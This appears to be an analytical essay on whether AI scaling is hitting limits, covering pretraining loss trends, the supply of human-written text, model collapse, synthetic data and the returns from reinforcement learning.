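The scaling formulas of 2020 already included diminishing returns, so seeing them now doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes this point in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, arguing that returns have always diminished and that people who complain about it can only mean that results have become worse than the known power laws would predict.

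Developers can test whether a large model improves as much as expected. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, extend it to the planned size, and compare the predicted loss with the finished model's. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 and accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A final loss well above the prediction would be a much worse sign for further scaling than a high training cost alone.

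People sometimes look for a limit to scaling in benchmark scores instead. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plotted models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against training compute and drew an S-shaped curve through them that levels off near 95%. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10²⁵ FLOP, three at 10²⁶ and less than one beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to human-like general intelligence.

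This is weak evidence because he chose a curve that has to flatten, anchored it to two models, and took its exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues instead of measuring it. Scores on any test flatten near its limit, so the flattening mostly reflects the limits of MMLU-Pro and is very little evidence of what larger models could do on harder tests.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Ord's paradox depends on loss being a sensible measure of returns. If a small reduction in loss can bring a large increase in ability, scaling may have been a good investment.

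A small drop in average loss can accompany a large gain in capability. Suppose that 99 of every 100 tokens in a computer program are routine, and that choosing the remaining one requires understanding the problem. A new model raises the probability of choosing correctly on those difficult tokens from 5% to 50% but doesn't improve on the rest. Its loss on a difficult token falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.023. For a program with ten difficult tokens, the chance of getting all ten right rises from about one in ten trillion to about one in a thousand. If a test can identify a working program, making a thousand attempts may be practical.

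The same 0.023 fall in loss could also come from something trivial, such as better guesses at how programmers name variables or word comments. So developers can't tell from a change in loss how much more a model can do, and have to test the model instead.

Pachocki believes that the valuable kind of improvement has dominated so far. He links a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's code to productive step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 to the recent advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, makes the same observation in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. People noticed these links after the fact, so they provide little basis for predicting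 which abilities will appear when the loss falls by another 0.05.

GPT-4.5 is a difficult case for Pachocki's view. OpenAI released this very large model in February 2025, and according to Mowshowitz, its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Yet many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as believing that OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. A better base model was clearly not enough. GPT-4.5's loss may have reflected abilities that OpenAI did not yet know how to bring out through post-training, but that is hard to verify. Still, returns from pretraining can look worse than they are until the later stages of training improve.

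### OpenAI's loss figures

Companies rarely publish pretraining losses for their leading models, so the figures OpenAI released on 22 November 2026 offer a chance to see whether pretraining has stalled. OpenAI tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same body of its own computer code. These losses cannot be compared with the loss of 1.94 from the Chinchilla formula, because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

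The loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then changed little through GPT-5.2 in late 2025, except in GPT-4.5. It began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and later reached 0.76.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the series. On their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the calculation.

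The earlier line makes progress before 2026 look steadier than it was. It falls by only 0.07 to 0.09 in total, about as much as the loss fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The series is better described as a large early improvement, a plateau of almost three years and then a rapid fall. If the recent slope continued, the loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months, but that slope is based on a handful of models and less than a year of data, which is too little for a reliable extrapolation.

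#### Why the plateau ended

OpenAI had largely stopped scaling up pretraining by late 2025. This is a simpler explanation for the figures up to then than pretraining having hit a wall, though the figures alone could reasonably have suggested that it had. According to a 2025 Transformer article, each major GPT model until then had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Another such step would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

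One reason was the limited supply of chips. By You's estimates, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more. That could have tied up about half of the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. The other reason was that reasoning models offered a more efficient way to turn compute into performance. Transformer therefore called this a pause in the growth of pretraining, and reported that researchers at Epoch expected growth to resume with GPT-6.

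OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems automating the work. The company has an obvious interest in presenting its investments as successful, but outsiders have reached a similar view. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the LessWrong forum, for example, connects the break in METR's chart with a model from around March 2026 code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI first fixed problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining, then applied two years of accumulated ideas, and then used chips it had bought in the meantime. Outsiders usually estimate that a large run takes three to four months, so the five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another one.

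gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but regards it as the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. It does seem the most likely one. It needs no new mechanism, and it accounts for the plateau as well as for the fall. If it is right, part of the recent speed came from a backlog that OpenAI can only use up once. The slope should then become less steep, even with no new obstacle, and people may mistake that for a wall as well.

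#### Whether returns have become worse than the law

OpenAI's series cannot directly settle Gwern's question because its horizontal axis is time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the figures as confirmation that pretraining still works, but would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that graph, a flat stretch could mean either that more compute brought no improvement or that OpenAI added very little compute.

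If reducible loss on OpenAI's code follows the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, we can roughly estimate how much more effective compute it would take to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76. The estimate depends on the irreducible loss, which OpenAI does not know.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6 times |
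| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 74 times |
| 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 970 times |

The same published numbers are consistent with either a sixfold or an almost thousandfold increase. The floor can hardly be much above 0.68, because Pachocki expects his company's models to reach that level.

If effective compute for pretraining had grown fifteenfold a year over the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4, it would have increased about 13,000 times. That is far more than any row of the table. Either OpenAI put much less than that into pretraining, or it got less out of it than the Chinchilla formula predicts. The first explanation has independent support from the estimates of GPT-5's compute. But nobody outside the company can rule out the second, and it would be precisely the kind of bad news that Gwern describes. (The exponent may also simply be different for code.)

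#### Whether the fall is real

Mowshowitz relays a more basic worry from Ord, that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of test data.

A small test set is less of a concern here than changes that affected only some models. All 13 models predicted the same code, so an unusually difficult sample would have raised every model's loss.

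One such change is the new tokenizer that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o in 2024. Mowshowitz mentions the worry that the figures may not correct for it. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. If a model has a total loss of 900 on a passage of 1,000 tokens, its average is 0.90. If an equally good model divides the same passage into 950 longer tokens, its average is about 0.95. A switch to longer tokens in 2024 would therefore have hidden some progress and made the plateau look flatter than it was. It could not have produced the steep fall two years later, unless OpenAI had since switched to shorter tokens. Reporting the loss per character would avoid this problem.

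The choice of training data could make the graph misleading in a more serious way. Raschka cites the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous decisions that still improve pretraining. A model trained on more code will predict code better, but it may be no better at law or history. OpenAI itself says that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data it trained them on. If OpenAI raised the share of code around the start of 2026, the graph would exaggerate its models' general improvement. Such a change would also fit Epoch AI's finding that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same series for ordinary text.

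Newer models might also have an advantage because they have seen more code like OpenAI's, or because earlier models wrote some of it. One outside result is evidence against this being the main explanation. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test set, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably did not train it on OpenAI's private code. This suggests that a model can reach a loss well below GPT-4's without special familiarity with the test, though a single model's score cannot show how quickly loss has fallen.

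Future loss figures may be harder to trust than these. OpenAI published its series to argue for common safety limits based on loss. Such limits would give companies a reason to make their models' loss look high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to tokens that occur. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones or disagree about whether an unusual tokenizer or training objective counts as cheating. A flat loss curve would then no longer be good evidence of a stall.

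Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a plateau in pretraining would come too late to prevent rapid progress. They do not test this possibility, which depends on how much post-training can add to a given base model.

Most of the detailed evidence on pretraining since 2022 comes from OpenAI, which chose the test, the models and when to publish. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published a loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who worked on the 2020 scaling law. The loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI's progress is peculiar to its own code. Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after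 pretraining. To show whether those forecasts still hold at the largest scale, the two companies would have to publish the compute behind each model and the loss they had predicted for it.

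## The supply of human-written training data

Under the Chinchilla formula, developers get the most from their compute when they enlarge the training text along with the model. But chip production can grow much faster than the amount of text people write, which rises only slightly each year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

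### How much public text there is

Nobody has counted the text on the web, so the figures in this debate are estimates. Most of them go back to Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper that its authors revised heavily in 2024. They start from Google's search index, which they think covers about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

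250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three numbers are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The team therefore ran the calculation many times with different plausible values. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Based on experiments with filters, the team thinks developers can train on only 10% to 40% of this text, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model much. But they can use the same text more than once, which makes it equivalent to two to five times as much text. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition triples its effective size, the supply is about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, where Villalobos did this work, reports that figure with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

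The usable stock of text depends on training methods as well as on how much people have written. In 2022 Epoch expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Two years later it had moved the date to 2028, because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text did little harm.

### When training could use it up

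The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year and held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Four more years of that growth would bring them to about 330 trillion tokens, more than the estimated stock of public text. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on compute. Their median estimate is that public text will be used up in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

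The same limit follows from the size of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training uses compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a one-trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens, and training it takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of a 300-trillion-token stock |
|---|---|---|---|
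| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 7% |
| 3 trillion | 60 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 20% |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 67% |
| 15 trillion | 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 100% |

The first row is close to the largest known training runs, so a developer that follows the rule still has plenty of text. If its compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach the last row in about three and a half years. But the rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the best ratio for these models may be different.

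Developers often train on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Meta used about ten times that ratio for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. If leading developers use five times the recommended ratio, Epoch AI expects the stock of human-written text to run out in 2027, and at a hundred times it would already have run out in 2025.

Outsiders can't tell how close any company is to using up the supply of human-written text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), a form published in July under the European Union's AI Act, reports that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text. That is the highest range on the form, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or 200 trillion.

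Later estimates are similar. In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates that training sets grow 2.7-fold a year and considers it plausible that public text will run out before 2027. According to Data Stewards, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still cites the range from 2026 to 2032.

Some kinds of text are much scarcer than the total suggests. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, and Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the same share of the 510 trillion tokens is Chinese, there are fewer than seven trillion Chinese tokens before filtering. Those alone would be too few to train a one-trillion-parameter model under the 20-to-1 rule, although much of what the model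 learns from English would carry over.

Running out of new text would not stop progress immediately, because developers could keep training larger models on the same text. In the Chinchilla formula, this reduces the loss from limited model size but not the loss from limited data. Epoch AI calculates that the benefit would level off at the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in compute, or about three years of scaling if compute grows fivefold a year. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

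### Repeating the same text

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the gains fade quickly after that. The 2023 scaling law predicts that the loss falls slightly with every further epoch, but Muennighoff and colleagues had left out most of the runs in which it rose.

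Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained models on only 200 million tokens with unlimited compute, to imitate a future in which text is scarce relative to computing power. When the models trained on the same text too many times, they began to memorise it and got worse at predicting text they had not seen. Making the models larger helped only a little, and beyond 600 million parameters it made them worse.

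The team then changed the training. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each step, which makes memorising harder. The best setting for large models turned out to be about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as the number of parameters N (in billions) grew:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

A model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, so making it larger would help little. But the team got below that limit by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. One explanation is that each model learns different patterns from the same text. With the best settings, the limit for averaging many models of 300 million parameters each was 3.27.

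Combining very many very large models would match ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. This gain would be in addition to the gain from repeating text, because the ordinary training in this comparison already repeats it as often as is useful. If demand for training text grows 2.4-fold a year, the gain would delay the shortage by slightly less than two years.

It is unknown whether developers could get this gain at full scale. The experiment used less than a millionth of the estimated stock, and the factor of 5.17 comes from extending fitted curves to infinitely many, infinitely large models. More encouragingly, a single model trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of the benefit at an eighth of their combined size. In a test on mathematical text, the team's method with 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training with 73 billion, which suggests a larger benefit in the specialised fields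 where text is scarcest.

Later work has mostly refined this approach. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn more from repeated text if developers cut it into new sequences for every epoch and update the weights after smaller batches. Smaller batches slow training, however, because they are harder to spread over many chips. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests another remedy, altering the text slightly on each pass. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses a separate scaling law to predict the best loss that a given amount of unique text allows. If such laws hold for large models, developers could calculate in advance how much a shortage of text would reduce their models' performance.

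### Private text, images and video

Much of what people write never appears in a search index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a thousand trillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also gravely violate people's privacy. The writing is often poor, and competing companies own it.

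Developers use some private text. OpenAI's form lists archives from partners, datasets from other companies, and ChatGPT conversations where the user's settings allow it, but the company does not give amounts. Paying people to write ordinary text would be far too expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

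Images and video could add to the supply. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web held images equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and video equivalent to 1,350 trillion, but judged that this was not enough to prevent a shortage. A year later Epoch AI wrote that such material might increase the public stock tenfold or more. The two statements are largely compatible, because if data use grows 2.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase lasts 2.3 years and only postpones the shortage to about 2030.

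Both figures rest on a convention about how many tokens to count per second of video. Dividing the video more finely would produce more tokens without adding any information. It is also unclear how much a model learns about law or programming from films. OpenAI reports between 10,000 and one million hours of video for GPT-5.2. At 30 tokens a second, the rate Epoch AI uses, even a million hours comes to about 108 billion tokens, or roughly 1% of the minimum amount of text. OpenAI used part of that video only as captions and transcripts. Developers have hardly begun to use this source, perhaps because it has not yet been worth the cost.

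### How model collapse works

Models can produce almost unlimited text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Model-generated training data, called synthetic data, is useful only if the next model can learn something from it, and it can also make that model worse.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when they trained each model on the output of the one before it, the models produced nonsense within a few generations. They called this process model collapse. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, an article in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, explains that the models treat rare cases as errors and lose them.

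Chance alone is enough to lose them, as a small example shows:

1. Doctors write 1,000 case reports, and two of them describe a rare disease.
2. A model learns from these reports that the disease appears in 0.2% of cases. It then writes 1,000 new reports at exactly that rate.
3. On average two of the new reports mention the disease, but the number varies. There is a 14% chance that none do.
4. The next model trains only on the new reports. If none mention the disease, this model has no way to know that it exists, and neither do any of its successors.
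5. If one report mentions it, the rate has halved to 0.1%. The chance of losing the disease in the next round is then 37%.

There is about a 54% chance that the disease has vanished after five rounds, and about a 71% chance after ten. Influenza, which might appear in 200 of the reports, has no comparable chance of vanishing. The models in this example make only chance errors. Real models also tend to favour likely phrases, so they lose rare cases faster.

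Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* describes early model collapse as the stage when output still reads well but has become blander and less varied. In late collapse, errors have built up over generations of models until the text makes no sense. According to the article, nobody has yet seen this happen to an AI system in public use.

### Keeping the human text

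In the example, developers discarded the doctors' reports at each generation. If they instead keep those reports and add the synthetic ones, the two original cases stay in the training data, though the disease may make up a smaller share of it.

Errors also stop building up. Suppose each model only estimates the average of some quantity, such as adult height, from n measurements. If σ² is the variance of a single measurement, the first estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. The model then generates n artificial measurements around its estimate, and the next model makes its estimate from those.

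- If each new set replaces the old one, every generation adds another σ²/n. The error variance after k generations is k × σ²/n, which grows without limit.
- If each new set joins the old ones, the k-th set makes up only 1/k of the data, so it adds only (σ²/n)/k². The total is (σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²), which never exceeds 1.65 × σ²/n.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar bound in 2024 for a simple regression model, and found in experiments with language models that adding synthetic data to human data avoided collapse. Live Science reports that a team including the physicist Yasser Roudi found that a single human data point was enough to prevent collapse in simple statistical models such as the bell curve, even when all the other data were synthetic. But a bell curve requires estimating only two numbers, and one human sentence could not preserve millions of rare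 facts in a language model.

Developers already keep their old text. OpenAI collected the web data for GPT-5.2 from about 2018 onwards, so some of it predates ChatGPT. The kind of model collapse that Shumailov and colleagues produced is therefore unlikely to happen by accident at a large AI company. The greater risk is that new events and new knowledge enter the data only through web pages that models wrote.

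Avoiding collapse does not solve the shortage of data. In the height example, the error with accumulated data never falls below that of the first model, because the artificial measurements add nothing about people's height to what the first model had already learned. Language models learn less efficiently than the model in that example, so going over the same information again can sometimes improve them. Kim and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate another of the same size and design had a lower loss than the original. Still, there must be a limit to how much a model can improve without new information.

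### What a checker adds

A program that tests the output can supply such information. Suppose a model solves a type of mathematical problem in 10% of its attempts. If it makes 20 attempts at each of 1,000 problems and a program discards every wrong answer, about 2,000 correct solutions remain. A model can then train on only correct solutions, even though about 90% of the attempts were wrong.

This is why synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, entirely on synthetic data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. A shortage of human text matters much less in such fields.

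The checker must be very accurate, especially on hard problems. If it wrongly accepts 5% of the incorrect answers in the example, 31% of the solutions it keeps are wrong. If the model solves only 1% of the problems, that share rises to 83%. Where no program can check the answer, developers use another model, which may make the same mistakes as the first.

AI companies are investing heavily in producing training data despite obstacles. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, some people guess that this work takes around 20% of the companies' compute, which would mean billions of dollars a year each. The article also reports doubts about whether money can remove the obstacles within months and whether what models learn from synthetic data will carry over to other work.

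Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues instead that AI systems doing AI research could invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs. People learn to speak and reason from far less text than models do, so such methods are possible in principle. But the argument assumes that AI gets very good at research before the data runs short.

### Less new text in public

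AI tools may also be reducing how much people write in public. Developers of language models have relied for training data on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions and vote on each other's answers. At its peak in 2014, the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month. Two years after ChatGPT's release, it received fewer than 50,000, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The article attributes the whole drop to ChatGPT, but it also uses the 2014 peak as the figure for late 2022, when the site had already been shrinking.

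Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues isolated the effect better in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back about equally.

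Another study, which 爱范儿 describes, followed 24,304 active contributors for 17 months after ChatGPT appeared. It found that the most skilled were more likely to leave. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%. The two studies' findings differ on who left, possibly because the second covers a longer period and only people who had been active.

The loss is trivial in volume. Even if each question and its answers took up 1,000 tokens, 150,000 fewer questions a month would mean less than two billion fewer tokens a year, compared with a stock of 300 trillion. The loss still matters because these answers were up to date and other programmers had checked them. When a new version of a programming tool comes out, someone has to work out how to fix its faults, and fewer people now publish the fixes they find.

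People who once asked questions on public websites now often ask a chatbot instead, and the company that runs it holds the text. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex unless users opt out. A coding session can also show whether a fix worked. Companies with many users could therefore lose little training data, while universities and smaller developers lose a source that used to be open to everyone.

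Website owners are closing off text as well. They can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. They found that in a single year, new restrictions had fully closed off about 5% of C4's tokens, and 28% of the tokens from its most important and best-maintained sites. OpenAI says its crawler is designed to obey robots.txt, and that the company also looks for these restrictions when it uses collections made by others. A developer that ignores the restrictions has more text to train on, unless a court intervenes.

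These losses are mainly of good, recent text, and they barely show up in estimates of the total stock. Despite them, the prediction error of OpenAI's models on computer code fell steeply in 2026. But models can generate and test their own practice material in programming, so that fall is weak evidence about subjects where only people can supply new material.

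## Returns from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The programs that filter synthetic data by checking answers can also score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning (RL). From late 2024, most of the improvement in the leading models came from this kind of training and from letting the trained models reason for longer. With both methods, each further gain takes more compute than the last, but developers started from such small amounts that the first gains took little compute.

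### How training on checkable tasks works

In RL with verifiable rewards, a model practises on problems whose solutions a program can check. With GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, one round goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, for example from a mathematics competition.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, often 16. Each consists of a long chain of thought and a final answer.
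3. A program gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
5. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

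Reinforcement learning (RL) works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. In some RL methods, the model attempts each problem several times, for example 16, and learns from the difference between each attempt's score and the average. If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16.

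The early gains took little extra compute because developers had been using so little for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to train R1-Zero with RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. From that level, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only about a third. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

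Such jumps can't go on for long. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute. Capabilities kept improving quickly in 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining also improved sharply, so outsiders can't tell how much RL was still contributing.

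### A ceiling for each recipe

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large public study of how RL scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematical problems and tested them on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve as compute C grew:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling, the score that the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to what the team measured for its best recipe, the curve looks like this:

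| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | |
| 0.5 | 20% | 14 points |
| 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 | 80% | 30 points |
| 4 | 94% | 14 points |
| 8 | 98% | 4 points |

Returns from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning first grow and then shrink sharply, whereas pretraining loss declines by an amount that shrinks slowly. A developer who extrapolated from only the middle of the curve would greatly overestimate later gains.

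The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. The best recipe had a ceiling of only 61%, so the limit was not simply a lack of questions left to get right.

However, the ceiling depends on the model and the recipe. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised it. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling than the main 8-billion-parameter test model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. So when one RL run levels off, the developer may be able to make further gains with a better recipe or a better base model. Relying on better base models would make RL depend on continued progress in pretraining.

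It is unclear how far such forecasts can be trusted outside mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the forecasts' reliability varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

### How little a long attempt teaches

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Ord argues that RL is a very inefficient way to learn. He measures the information available to the model in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

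Late in pretraining, a model gets about three bits of information from each new token. In reinforcement learning, an attempt that a program marks right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long it is. For a 10,000-token attempt, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 1/30,000 of the pretraining figure. Ord guesses that tasks at the limit of o3's ability took about a million tokens, which would make the pretraining figure about three million times higher. An attempt provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half of the time. At a success rate of 1%, the result is so predictable that it provides 0.08 bits on average.

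Ord lists reasons to discount his numbers. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worthless, while knowing whether an attempt worked is almost always useful. Developers can also give partial credit, for instance to a program that passes seven of ten tests.

Returns from RL diminish faster only if the information per token keeps falling. This happens when developers move to longer tasks, as they must to build agents that can work alone for weeks. If RL instead always needed 30,000 times as much compute per bit, it would be inefficient from the start, but each doubling of compute could still bring the same gain.

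Ord suspects that RL produces narrower gains than pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model about thousands of subjects that its developers never thought of, whereas RL mainly improves what they chose to train. One of his examples is a DeepMind program that played Go better than any human but could not play tic-tac-toe. Cheng and colleagues found a less extreme version of this when they trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematical problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. These are small models and the training was short, so companies that train on many subjects at once may see broader gains.

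### Whether RL adds ability or reliability

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts can in some sense already do it. Researchers therefore also test models by letting them try each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

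| Attempts (k) | p = 1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this kind of test on several families of models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better than the base models with one or a few attempts, but worse with many. The team also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the RL-trained models used. They concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve, and that training on a stronger model's outputs can go beyond this limit.

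RL can raise a model's average score on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% but makes the model stop using the approach that the second one needs, so its success rate on the second falls to zero. The average score with one attempt per problem rises from 5% to 30%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,000 attempts falls from 100% to 50%.

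Other researchers got the opposite result. In the ProRL project, which Khatri and colleagues summarise, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported that it used solution strategies the base model lacked.

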